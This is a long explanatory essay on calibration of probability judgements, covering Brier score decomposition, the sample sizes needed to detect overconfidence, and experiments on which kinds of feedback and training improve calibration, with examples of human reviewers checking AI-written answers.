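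Smaller errors take many more judgements to detect. Suppose a reviewer writes 95% and is really right 90% of the time. Over *n* judgements, luck moves the share right up and down with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is her true chance of being right. The trainer needs a cut-off below which he will call her overconfident. To accuse a calibrated reviewer only 5% of the time, he puts it 1.645 standard deviations below 95%. To catch the overconfident reviewer 80% of the time, it has to lie 0.84 of her standard deviations above 90%. Both distances must fit into the five-point gap, so

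*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05]² ≈ 149.

Mistakes are so rare at these levels that the approximation is slightly too low, and an exact calculation gives a figure closer to 180 judgements, all made at 95%. The reviewer in the example used that level for one verdict in five, so she would need about 900 judgements in total. A ten-point gap takes fewer judgements to detect. The same formula gives about 110 to tell 80% from 70%, which is still almost three times as many as she made at that level.

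These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. If the four wrong verdicts at 95% all came from one misleading source document, they are closer to a single mistake, and the 1.6% no longer applies.

Luck also adds to calibration error on average. Even a perfectly calibrated person's results will fall above the diagonal in some groups and below it in others, and squaring makes both kinds of deviation count as error. The expected calibration error for such a person is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the confidence levels used, divided by the total number of judgements. With the reviewer's three levels, that is (0.24 + 0.16 + 0.0475) / 100 = 0.0045, nearly half of her measured 0.0095.

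In *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, Ferro and Fricker (2012) prove that no version of the decomposition can remove this bias completely, though theirs reduces it. The standard version also underestimates outcome variability and can either overestimate or underestimate discrimination. Researchers who test AI systems face the same problem when they group a system's answers by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) measure the bias in that average and identify better estimators. The average gap in the reviewer's record is nine points, but a perfectly calibrated person with the same three groups would typically show a gap of about five.

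Using more groups makes matters worse. If the reviewer had written a different number beside every verdict (71%, 71.5%, 72% and so on) and the trainer treated each number as its own group, every group would hold one judgement and be either 100% or 0% right. Her discrimination score would then be perfect, and her whole Brier score would be attributed to calibration. Stone and Opel suspect that a milder form of this affected a 1988 training experiment by Sharp and colleagues, where discrimination seemed to improve after feedback. The trainees may just have started using more confidence levels, which raises the discrimination score without any gain in skill.

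The trainer should therefore choose a few broad groups before he sees the results. He should also distrust the corrected score of 0.2150, because he worked out the corrections (55%, 70% and 80%) from the same 100 judgements he then scored. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, this kind of calculation overstates what recalibration can achieve. A fair test would apply the corrections to the reviewer's next 100 judgements.

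### Gaming a calibration score

A reviewer who is right 66% of the time can bring her calibration error to zero by writing 66% beside every verdict, as long as her accuracy holds. But her colleagues then can't tell from these numbers which verdicts to recheck.

She could also make a poorly calibrated group look well calibrated after the fact. Of the 40 verdicts she marked 80%, 28 were right. If she now wrote 80% beside 20 verdicts that she knew to be right, the group would become 48 out of 60, or 80%. The curve would no longer show her earlier overconfidence because her underconfidence on the new verdicts would offset it.

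Neither trick improves her expected Brier score. Each of the 20 certain verdicts scores 0.04, when an honest 100% would have scored 0. If she sincerely believes her 60%, 80% and 95%, the proof above implies that she should expect writing 66% throughout to raise her score by 0.026 per judgement.

Stating 66% for every case would have scored 0.2244, slightly better than the 0.2245 for her honest answers, because her overconfidence cancelled the benefit of telling cases apart. A reviewer who has seen such a record can do better honestly by lowering her numbers while keeping her groups. The scoring rule's protection against dishonest answers also depends on the reviewer's goal. If a company gives a prize only to the reviewer with the best Brier score of the month, she may improve her chance of winning by writing extreme numbers and hoping to be lucky.

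Good calibration doesn't require knowledge of the subject. Foster and Hart recount a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes. Foster and Hart describe a simpler procedure that keeps an expert's grouping of cases but replaces her stated probability with the share of earlier cases in the same group that came true. In the long run, its Brier score is at least as good as the expert's would be with her calibration error removed. Calibration is therefore easy to produce once outcomes are available, but sorting the cases requires someone who can tell them apart.

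### Can a rational person be badly calibrated?

Some theorists doubt that a calibration record shows anything about whether a person's probabilities were reasonable. Subjectivists hold that a probability is a degree of belief, so, as Lichtenstein and colleagues explain in their 1982 review, there is no correct probability for it to match. Subjectivists instead require coherence, which means that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability and that she revises them properly when she learns something new.

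Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, used existing theorems to work out when a coherent person should expect to be calibrated. She should always expect it if she learns every previous outcome before she makes her next judgement. If she gets no feedback and the order of the cases makes no difference to her, she should expect it only if she regards the cases as independent, so that learning the outcome of one wouldn't change her probability for another.

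Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers from a new AI system. She thinks it equally likely that the system gets 90% of such answers right or only 50%, and she can't tell good answers from bad by reading them. Her coherent probability for each answer is therefore 70%. Since either about 90 or about 50 of the answers will turn out correct, her 70% will look wrong by about 20 points in either case. She can know this in advance without having made a mistake. With feedback, the problem soon disappears. If nine of the first ten answers prove correct, her probability for the next one should rise to 89%.

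Independence is a hard condition to meet. According to *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, a person who is unsure of her own calibration will never regard two events as independent. Each outcome is evidence about how far she should trust her other numbers. Almost anyone with a reason to take calibration training is unsure in this way, so without feedback such a person has no basis for expecting a good record, even if she is perfectly coherent.

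*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves that a coherent forecaster who gets feedback expects to be well calibrated, and discusses the trouble this causes for the theory. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld argued that if every such forecaster is almost certain of her own long-run calibration, then long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster's opinions to another's. In the short run, he argued, a calibration score is improper and tempts people to hedge by giving the predictable average for a broad class of cases, such as the constant 66%, instead of using everything they know about the case in front of them. He also thought a calibration curve was useless for correcting someone's numbers unless the analyst considers how the questions are connected.

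Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people in calibration "may be misplaced", although Sarah Lichtenstein had published a training experiment with Baruch Fischhoff only two years earlier. They speculated that the evidence of overconfidence was still valid, even though nobody had tested whether people in those experiments saw the questions as independent.

People who rely on a reviewer need to know what to do when she writes 95%, and rarely need to know whether she is coherent. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* describes a forecaster whose 30% forecasts of rain come true 20% of the time, and suggests that a person using them might do best to read "30%" as 20%. Foster and Hart show that when someone chooses actions by taking a series of forecasts at face value, the calibration error, measured in that person's own gains and losses, equals the regret from having trusted the forecasts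 as stated. For the reviewer in the worked example, that regret depends on what her colleagues did with the four wrong answers she was 95% sure about.

The objections limit what a trainer can infer. *The calibration question* proposes that a subjectivist may attribute a bad run to luck, but has to weigh that explanation against the possibility that she knew too little. The calculation for 16 out of 20 is one way to weigh the two, but it is only as reliable as its assumption of independence. A trainer can make that assumption safer by drawing test cases from many sources and topics, so that a single misunderstanding can't affect a whole group of judgments. If the trainer also tells the reviewer each outcome before she judges the next case, she has the feedback that Kadane and Lichtenstein's more favourable result requires.

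## Which kinds of feedback improve calibration

In several experiments, people became better calibrated after seeing a summary of their own record. Telling people only whether each answer was right has worked far less reliably. Teaching them more about the subject helps them answer correctly, but it can make them more overconfident.

### Showing people their own record

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each. For every question, participants chose between two answers and stated their confidence. After each session, they received a calibration curve, a Brier score, and separate figures for calibration and overconfidence, and discussed the results with a researcher for five to ten minutes.

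Calibration improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. The last nine sessions, with 1,800 more questions, added little. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. However, the two experiments involved only 24 trainees, about a third of whom already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

A sudden gain makes sense if trainees only have to learn to write 75% where they used to write 90%. Stone and Opel suggest that people first form a judgement and then translate it into a number, and that calibration depends on the second step. If so, seeing their translation errors clearly once could be enough for trainees to correct most of them.

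Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested their trainees on other probability tasks, and found a modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. Trainees who had learned a general skill of translating their feelings into numbers should have improved on all of them. They had apparently learned how sure to be about two-choice quiz questions, and often didn't apply the lesson elsewhere. In 1961 the Adamses had likewise found that training on a series of tasks improved calibration on a new one, though by less than on the practised tasks. A reviewer who trains on quiz questions may therefore remain overconfident about medical summaries or computer code.

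The trainees in these experiments received several figures at once, so the results don't show which of them mattered. Benson and Önkal (1992) tested different kinds of feedback separately in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Their participants made 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. One group learned only the outcomes, a second received feedback on calibration, and a third received feedback on discrimination. The fourth received "covariance" feedback, which is based on another way of splitting the Brier score. It concerns how much higher a person's probabilities are for events that happen than for events that don't.

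Only the calibration feedback clearly helped. It improved calibration and reduced overforecasting, the tendency to give the named event too high a probability. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and the other two kinds did hardly better. This is unsurprising, since a forecaster who is told she separates winners from losers badly still doesn't know what to look for in a team.

The gain again came in one step, but between the second and third sessions, after people had received feedback twice. The smaller number of forecasts may explain the delay. If the true chance of being right is 70%, luck typically moves the share of correct answers by about six percentage points over 55 forecasts, but by only about three over 200 questions. Each point on a calibration curve is based on only some of the forecasts, so a forecaster who saw a jagged curve after 55 games had some reason to ignore it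 until a second curve confirmed it.

Feedback in this experiment also led people to use rounder probabilities, such as 70% instead of 73%, and those who received calibration or discrimination feedback used fewer different numbers. This probably doesn't explain the improvement in calibration, although using fewer numbers can make a person look better calibrated without any real change. The discrimination feedback group also used fewer numbers but did no better than the outcome group. Overforecasting is also a difference between two averages, which doesn't depend on how many different numbers a person uses.

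The main exception to this pattern is the 1988 experiment by Sharp and colleagues, in which calibration did not improve after feedback. Discrimination seemed to improve, but perhaps only because people used more confidence levels. As Stone and Opel describe it, participants had to supply their own answers to general-knowledge questions and left more than a third blank. The researchers dropped the blanks, so each person's scores came from few judgements. The result is too fragile to outweigh the other experiments, though it shows that performance feedback doesn't always improve calibration.

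### Teaching people about the subject

A manager might prefer to train reviewers in the work itself, such as how to recognize invented references. Stone and Opel compared this approach with performance feedback on a single task. They showed slides of paintings and sculptures to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. The slides were classed as hard (about 60% of people got them right) or easy (about 80%) based on an earlier test of 50 other students.

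All the students heard a short talk on calibration and then judged 100 slides, half of them hard. Then 29 students each saw a calibration curve of their own answers and spent two to five minutes with an experimenter, who explained it and suggested improvements. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, with a handout and a group quiz on 20 of the slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides. The feedback group could look at their curves while they worked, and the lecture group could look at their notes.

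| Before → after | Feedback on own record | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides, share right | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides, overconfidence | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 18.8 → 16.8 points |
| Easy slides, share right | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides, overconfidence | 4.2 → −2.2 points | 4.1 → 11.2 points | 4.9 → 2.3 points |

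Overconfidence on the hard slides fell by eight points in the feedback group and by two in the untrained group, so feedback accounts for about six points, a difference that was only just statistically significant. On the easy slides, the feedback group's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the untrained group for comparison, feedback would have appeared clearly effective on both kinds of slide.

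Adding a group's overconfidence to the share of slides it got right gives its average confidence. Before training, the feedback group's average confidence was 75% on the hard slides and 77% on the easy ones, although the students got 56% and 73% right. After training, it was 69% and 72%. The students had lowered their confidence on both kinds of slide, and because they had been only slightly overconfident on the easy ones, they ended up a little underconfident there.

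The feedback group improved its calibration mainly by giving up extreme answers. In the other two groups, 0% and 100% were the most common answers after training, and usually the worst calibrated. The feedback group rarely used them and gave most of its answers between 30% and 70%. At any given percentage, its answers were only slightly better calibrated than those of the other groups.

The students may have followed the experimenter's advice without learning much from their curves. In the individual sessions, the experimenter had stressed that they should avoid extreme answers when appropriate, and had asked each student to repeat the main advice. A fourth group that heard the advice but saw no curve would have shown how much the curves added.

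The lecture, by contrast, raised the share of correct answers by 14 points on the hard slides and by seven on the easy ones. Average confidence rose by about 15 points on both, to 90% and 92% respectively. On the hard slides, confidence and accuracy rose by roughly the same amount, so overconfidence did not change. On the easy slides, where there was less left to learn, confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy.

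Stone and Opel argue that this was a reasonable mistake. The students knew they had learned something useful, but nobody had told them how much it had improved their performance. The handout also presented the features of each period as near-certain signs of it, so students may have expected to get almost everything right.

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to tell American handwriting from European. Those who had studied samples got 71% right, compared with 51% for those who hadn't, and were better calibrated. The researchers attributed the better calibration to the hard-easy effect, since the training had made the task easier. But the art lecture also made the hard slides easier without reducing overconfidence. Stone and Opel suggest that the handwriting trainees had less reason to think they had mastered the subject because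 they had to work out their own rules from the samples.

More information can raise confidence while hardly improving accuracy. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and psychology students a file on a man named Joseph Kidd in stages and asked them difficult questions about him. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy at first, but as they read more, their confidence rose while their accuracy barely changed.

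A lesson on invented references can still be worthwhile. On the hard slides, the lecture lowered the average Brier score from 0.287 to 0.233, while feedback lowered it from 0.293 to 0.259. Only the lecture group improved significantly more than the untrained group. By that score, the students who heard the lecture gave more useful probabilities despite their overconfidence, because they had become much better at telling the periods apart. Someone using their answers would still need to be suspicious of "100%". To address this, a manager could follow the lesson with a scored batch of new cases, so that reviewers find out how much they have improved. Stone and Opel likewise recommend combining the two kinds of training.

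### Telling people whether each answer was right

Outcome feedback is the easiest kind to provide, and many reviewers already receive it whenever someone finds an error they missed. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a reviewer is well calibrated. Suppose a trainer thinks that when a reviewer says she is 80% confident, she is equally likely to have a true accuracy of 80% or 60%. Her chance of a wrong verdict is 20% if she is calibrated and 40% if she is overconfident. If her next verdict is wrong, the probability that she is overconfident rises from 50% to 67%. If it is right, the probability falls to 43%. On average, the trainer would need roughly 30 verdicts at that confidence level to be 95% sure which accuracy is the true one, and many more to tell 80% from 75%.

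A reviewer who gets only outcomes has to remember the confidence she stated for each case and keep a separate mental tally for each confidence level while judging new cases. A calibration curve removes this work by showing how often she was right at each level.

A reviewer can still learn a lot about a case from a single outcome. If she learns that a reference she trusted was invented, she can go back to it and look for signs she missed. Outcome feedback might therefore improve discrimination without changing calibration. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, found results consistent with this in simple visual tasks, such as deciding which of two lines is farther from a central mark. When the tasks were difficult, telling people after each trial whether they were right improved discrimination but had no effect on calibration.

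Other experiments gave different results, and in one, feedback on just a few questions greatly changed people's confidence. Stone and Opel describe this 1987 study by Arkes and colleagues, in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were very hard. Half of the participants then learned how they had done. On the next 30 questions, those who hadn't heard their results were overconfident, while those who had were, if anything, slightly underconfident.

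Five outcomes could have this effect because people expected to get nearly all of them right. If someone is 95% sure of each of five answers and gets only two right, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, since a calibrated person would do that badly only about once in a thousand attempts. However, the practice items were trick questions, so doing badly on them didn't show how well people would do on a fairer set. The participants' new caution suited the next 30 questions fairly well, but it might have made them badly underconfident on easier ones. A trainer who opens with AI-written answers chosen for their hidden errors risks making reviewers underconfident in the same way.

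Outcome feedback can also make overconfidence worse, as Stankov and Crawford found on a vocabulary test in 1997, presumably because people thought they were doing better than they were. In the same year, Petrusic and Baranski reported that it improved calibration on a difficult task but not on an easy one.

Stone and Opel tried to reconcile these results by proposing that outcome feedback reduces overconfidence when it gives people an accurate impression of how well they are doing. On a hard test, people can easily see that they are making many mistakes, so the outcomes serve as rough performance feedback. This would explain the studies by Arkes and by Petrusic and Baranski in 1997. It fits Petrusic and Baranski's 1994 experiments less well, because those tasks were also difficult and calibration didn't improve. Stone and Opel offered the idea as a conjecture after the results were in. Testing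 it would require varying how visible people's mistakes are while keeping the questions the same.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) states that neither outcome feedback nor proper scoring rules improve calibration, and cites the 1994 visual experiments for part of that claim. This is about right as a rule of thumb for trainers, though the experiment by Arkes and colleagues shows that it has exceptions. Outcome feedback can change people's confidence, but a trainer who gives only outcome feedback has little control over the direction or size of the change.

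### Practising with an app

Individual sessions with a trainer are expensive, so several researchers have tried to replace them with software. Greenberg designed his Practical scoring rule for such an app. Two groups have since tested short training programmes that need no human trainer and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) ran a forecasting tournament with 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The training took less than 30 minutes and was unrelated to football. The more challenging version modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and the Brier score.

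Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence*, ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants. Participants chose the more populous of two large urban areas and stated their confidence. A control group received no feedback. An outcome group learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block what percentage they had got right. A performance group received the same feedback plus their Practical score after each question and a measure of their over- or underconfidence after each block. Neither form of feedback improved calibration.

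| | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Martin and Mandel |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 business students | 610 and 871 participants |
| Task tested | Forecasts of college football games | Comparing the populations of two urban areas |
| Training | Under 30 minutes in an app, on general material | Feedback during the test task itself |
| Comparison | Students matched on similar characteristics | Control group and outcome-feedback group |
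| Result | Modest improvement | No improvement |

The difference in tasks makes the disagreement more puzzling. Martin and Mandel looked for improvement on the same kind of question that people had practised, where it should be easiest to find. Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for it on an unrelated subject, although transfer of this kind had been limited at best in the 1980 experiments. If the football result is real, something in that app must teach a general skill that points and a summary figure don't.

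The result might also be a statistical accident. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared trained and untrained students using coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad groups with similar characteristics, such as experience or ability, and compares only people within the same group. This makes the comparison fairer on the measured characteristics, but it can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Researchers also choose which characteristics to match on and how broad to make the groups, and different choices can lead to different answers.

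The small number of games is also a problem. If the students all forecast the same 52 games, an unusual number of upsets would make anyone who had become more cautious, for any reason, look better calibrated. Adding students would not solve this, because each upset would affect all of them. Testing whether the trained students had found the right level of confidence would require more games, preferably from several seasons.

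Martin and Mandel also had a much better chance of detecting a small effect than the football study did. If they divided people evenly among their three groups, each group had about 200 members in the first experiment and 290 in the second. With groups that large, a simple comparison of averages will usually detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even if the football study had split its 153 students into just two equal groups, the difference would have had to be nearly twice as large to be detected reliably. When a small study does find a modest effect, it often overestimates it by chance.

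The city experiments are therefore better evidence for deciding whether to give reviewers an app that awards points, because they tested that kind of feedback directly, twice, on many people and against a control group. The football study is better evidence on whether a short course without a trainer can ever improve forecasts of real events in another field. It suggests that one can, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their study exploratory and describe the result as a proof of concept that needs further testing.

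There is also a good reason why points might fail to teach calibration. If a reviewer knows that she wrote 80% and was wrong, hearing that she lost 13.4 points teaches her nothing more about her calibration, because the score follows directly from those two facts. She also can't easily learn from the points over time. If she writes 80% when she should write 60%, correcting the mistake would gain her about 1.5 more points per question on average, but each 80% answer either gains 6.9 points or loses 13.4. With swings that large, she would need well over a hundred questions at that confidence level to notice the difference.

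The overconfidence figure that Martin and Mandel gave after each block didn't help either, though it should have been more useful because it covered many answers. Their result therefore also counts against some forms of performance feedback. One possible reason is that a single figure can't show which confidence levels are off. A person who hears that she was eight points overconfident doesn't know whether to lower all her numbers or only her 100%s, which she could have seen from a calibration curve. Participants also had nobody to explain the figure or suggest what to do about it.

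In the city experiments, people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were better calibrated overall. But they didn't improve more than anyone else from one block to the next. A company that wants well-calibrated reviewers might do better to test for calibration when choosing them than to rely on this kind of training afterwards.

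### Where the experiments agree

The clearest successes all came from feedback on a person's calibration over many judgements. Trainees improved after giving at least 100 answers, either in one session of judging art slides or over two sessions of forecasting football. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 trials or more. A reviewer who checks ten difficult cases a day would need two weeks of work to reach 100, and her confidence might change in the meantime.

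Feedback on calibration also didn't make people better at telling cases apart in these experiments. Stone and Opel found no such gain with the art slides, and they report that neither Lichtenstein and Fischhoff nor Benson and Önkal found one. People need to learn about the subject to get better at this. In the 1990s, Balzer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of task, in which people estimate a quantity from several clues. Information about the task accounted for most of the improvement, and information about people's own accuracy added nothing.

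In both of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments and in Benson and Önkal's, calibration improved in a single step, and further rounds added little or nothing. This suggests that a trainer can stop early with people who are already well calibrated and spend the time on those whose calibration curves are still far from the diagonal.

The experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the trainer. In the 1980 experiments and with the art slides, someone discussed the results with each person. People in the city experiments had no such discussion and also saw no calibration curve, so either difference could explain why they failed to improve. A company could test this by giving all its reviewers their curves and choosing half at random to spend five minutes with a trainer.

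## Whether training improves self-monitoring or only lowers confidence

After seeing their calibration curves, Stone and Opel's art students lowered their confidence on both hard and easy slides. It isn't clear whether they had become better at self-monitoring, which is the ability to tell which of one's judgements are likely to be right, or had only learned to report lower confidence.

If people start out overconfident, better self-monitoring and lower confidence will both improve their calibration. A trainer can tell which change occurred only by testing people on easy material as well. For example, a reviewer might get 60% right on a hard batch of AI-written answers and 90% right on an easy one.

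| Average confidence | Hard batch (60% right) | Easy batch (90% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% (15 points overconfident) | 82% (8 points underconfident) |
| After lowering every number by 10 points | 65% (5 points overconfident) | 72% (18 points underconfident) |
| After learning to judge difficulty better | 63% (3 points overconfident) | 88% (2 points underconfident) |

A trainer who tested a reviewer only on a hard batch would see almost the same improvement whether she had become better at judging her own accuracy or had only lowered her confidence. Lowering every confidence rating by the same amount leaves her verdicts in the same order, so colleagues who recheck the ones she is least sure of will recheck the same ones as before.

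If self-monitoring is a general ability, improving it should also help a reviewer with other kinds of work. A habit of stating lower confidence might carry over too, but it would help only where she was already overconfident.

Lower confidence alone can still change what people do. In *Thinking without knowing*, Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023) found that students playing blackjack who were more confident than their knowledge justified placed larger bets and used hints less. An overconfident reviewer who lowers her stated confidence might open more of the sources she would otherwise have trusted. A reviewer who was already underconfident might spend the time rechecking sound answers.

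### Analysts before and after a course

Kelly and Mandel tested the 70 Canadian intelligence analysts about a week before the commercial course and again afterward, usually within a few days. Each time, the analysts answered 40 questions about the populations of large urban areas. For half of the questions, they judged whether a statement comparing two areas was true or false and stated their confidence in the answer. For the other half, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained one area's population. Kelly and Mandel used results from an earlier group to match the two sets of questions.

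The analysts began overconfident on the ranges and underconfident on the statements, which the researchers had not expected. The approximate figures below are calculated from the averages and test statistics the researchers report.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contained the true value | about 38% | about 74% |
| Overconfidence on ranges | about 52 points | about 16 points |
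| Statements judged correctly | 80% | 76% |
| Average confidence on statements | about 70% | about 62% |
| Underconfidence on statements | about 10 points | about 14 points |

The course greatly reduced overconfidence on the ranges, if it caused the whole change. On the statements, the analysts were already underconfident, and their average confidence fell by about eight points. Their accuracy also fell by four points, possibly by chance, so their underconfidence grew by about four points. If their accuracy had not fallen, it would have grown by about eight.

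Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident and did not make them better at monitoring their own judgements. Fortunately, they used two tasks on which analysts made opposite errors. The course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only ranges, and harmful if they had tested only statements.

The content of the course fits their conclusion. It discusses overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and warns trainees that most people are overconfident, especially at first. Its tables show slight and extreme overconfidence but only slight underconfidence. The course includes a premortem but no matching exercise that asks trainees why they might be surer of an answer. It also tells trainees to start with extremely wide limits when they estimate ranges, which an analyst can do without any better idea of which populations she knows.

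After the course, the analysts still seemed to misjudge their own knowledge. They tended to give slightly narrower ranges for the urban areas they knew better, and those ranges contained the true population slightly less often. Both relationships were weak, but someone with good self-monitoring would narrow a range only as far as her knowledge justified.

The study had no control group of analysts who took both tests without the course, so Kelly and Mandel can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of taking a similar test twice. Repetition is unlikely to explain a 36-point fall in overconfidence on the ranges, but it could more plausibly explain the small growth in underconfidence on the statements. For instance, the confidence slider started at 50%, so analysts who took less care the second time may have left it closer to 50%. A slightly harder second set of questions would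 not explain the growth in underconfidence, because people usually become less underconfident as questions get harder.

The analysts' gains on one task were not significantly correlated with their gains on the other. The correlation was −0.06 for distance from perfect calibration and −0.10 for bias, which is average confidence minus the proportion correct. Kelly and Mandel argue that better self-monitoring should have produced related gains, so they count this as evidence for a shift in confidence.

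That argument is weaker than it looks, because a general habit of stating lower confidence should also produce correlated changes on the two tasks. The analysts who adopted the habit most fully would become less confident on both. The lack of correlation fits better with analysts having learned two separate lessons, to widen their ranges and to lower their percentages.

The near-zero correlation may also just reflect short tests. With 20 statements before the course and 20 after, luck alone would give the change in an analyst's bias a standard deviation of about 13 points. The reported statistics imply that the actual standard deviation was about 12. Luck could therefore explain almost all of the differences between analysts, so the correlation would probably have been close to zero whatever the course had taught them.

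Both of Kelly and Mandel's measures compare average confidence with the overall share of correct answers, so neither measures discrimination. An analyst who lowered all her numbers and also became better at picking out her doubtful answers would have got the same results as one who only lowered her numbers. The study is therefore good evidence that confidence fell, but it can't rule out that case-by-case judgement also improved.

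### Trained people up to a year later

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 two-choice questions, some easy and some hard, to 15 people from their original training experiments, 12 untrained people, and eight researchers who knew the literature on calibration, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. The trained group had finished its sessions between three months and a year earlier.

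The questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events happened first. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff sorted them into easy and hard before looking at anyone's answers. They divided the larger of the two numbers behind each question by the smaller, assuming that similar numbers make a question harder, and counted the 250 questions with the largest ratios as easy. People got 81% of those right and 58% of the others. Earlier studies had often called a question hard because many participants got it wrong, a method that exaggerates the hard-easy effect.

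| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Researchers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity to difficulty is the rise in a person's average confidence from the hard questions to the easy ones, divided by the rise in their accuracy. It equals 1 if confidence rises as much as accuracy. Accuracy rose by about 24 percentage points here, so a sensitivity of 0.30 means confidence rose by only about 7 points, and 0.60 means about 14.

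Months after its last session, the trained group had less than half the calibration error of the untrained group. Trained people gave 100% confidence on 10% of their answers and were right on 96% of those, while untrained people gave it on 22% and were right on 85%. But the trained group was no more sensitive to difficulty than the untrained group, as one would expect if its members had mainly become less confident.

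Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that the trained group was really better calibrated. They estimated how hard a test would have to be for each group to show neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. The untrained group would need a test on which they got about 78% right, the trained group 63%, and the researchers 58%. The trainees got 67% right on this test, the same as in their last round of training. They may have scored best on calibration because the test's difficulty happened to suit the level of confidence they had learned. The untrained group might have been better calibrated than the trained group on an easier test, where people got nearly 80% right.

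The comparison has other weaknesses. Eight of the original 24 trainees did not take part, and the researchers left out a ninth, who had apparently misread some questions. The untrained people came from a job listing, so the groups weren't randomly assigned. Six of the trainees had seen all 500 questions before, though without learning the answers. The results suggest that lower confidence can last for months after training, but they don't show that a skill lasted.

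The eight researchers had learned about overconfidence by studying it in other people. All eight were underconfident, whereas 11 of the 12 untrained people were overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought they and their colleagues had overcorrected. Similar staff at their old institute had been severely overconfident when tested years earlier, before they knew about calibration. Warning reviewers about overconfidence at the start of a course could therefore lower their confidence before they receive any feedback, perhaps by too much.

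The researchers were also the most sensitive to difficulty, which a general drop in confidence would not explain. However, they knew more of the answers, and people who know more may more easily see which questions are hard. Nobody had measured their sensitivity before they began their research, so the study can't show whether that research improved it.

A well-calibrated reviewer can have a sensitivity below 1. If she states her overall percentage of correct verdicts as her confidence in every verdict, she is perfectly calibrated, but her sensitivity is zero. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than each group's distance from 1.

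All three groups, including the researchers, underestimated what they knew on easy questions. When they wrote 50%, meaning a pure guess, they were right about 60% of the time. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested that full sensitivity to difficulty might require a second step, in which a person decides how sure she feels, then adjusts her number if people often get that kind of question wrong. They had not consciously done this themselves, and they did not test whether it works.

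### Rewarding people for well-judged confidence

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, report better evidence that training can improve self-monitoring. In their online experiment, 61 people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Training lasted eight sessions of 270 judgements each. After every 27 judgements, participants saw how many points they had earned.

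The 29 people in the trained group earned points when their confidence matched their accuracy, while the 32 in the control group earned points for coping with harder images. A program kept everyone close to 75% correct by adjusting the brightness, so the trained group's confidence could not improve merely because the task had become easier. Before and after training, both groups also took tests without feedback, one on the brightness task and one on a memory task in which they chose which of two words or shapes they had seen earlier.

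The trained group's calibration score (1 minus the Brier score) rose, while the control group's fell. The statistical analysis supported a gain of similar size on the memory task, which nobody had trained on.

But confidence also changed in the study by Carpenter and colleagues, this time rising. Their scoring formula helps to explain why. It treated ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as probabilities of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so a rating of 3 earns the best expected score when the chance of being right is between 50% and 83%, and a rating of 4 is best above that. Ratings of 1 and 2 lose points even for someone who knows she is guessing.

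A person who is right 75% of the time and always answers 2 can expect a calibration score of 0.64. If she switches to always answering 3, she can expect 0.81. In both cases, her ratings don't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Calibration scores could therefore rise on both tasks just because people had stopped using the low ratings.

Carpenter and colleagues therefore used a separate measure called metacognitive efficiency. It measures how well a person's confidence ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones, relative to how well she performs the task. A value of 1 means the ratings are as informative as a standard model of decision-making predicts from her performance. Efficiency on the tests rose in the trained group (*p* = 0.015) and did not change significantly in the control group. The difference between the groups was also significant (*p* = 0.011).

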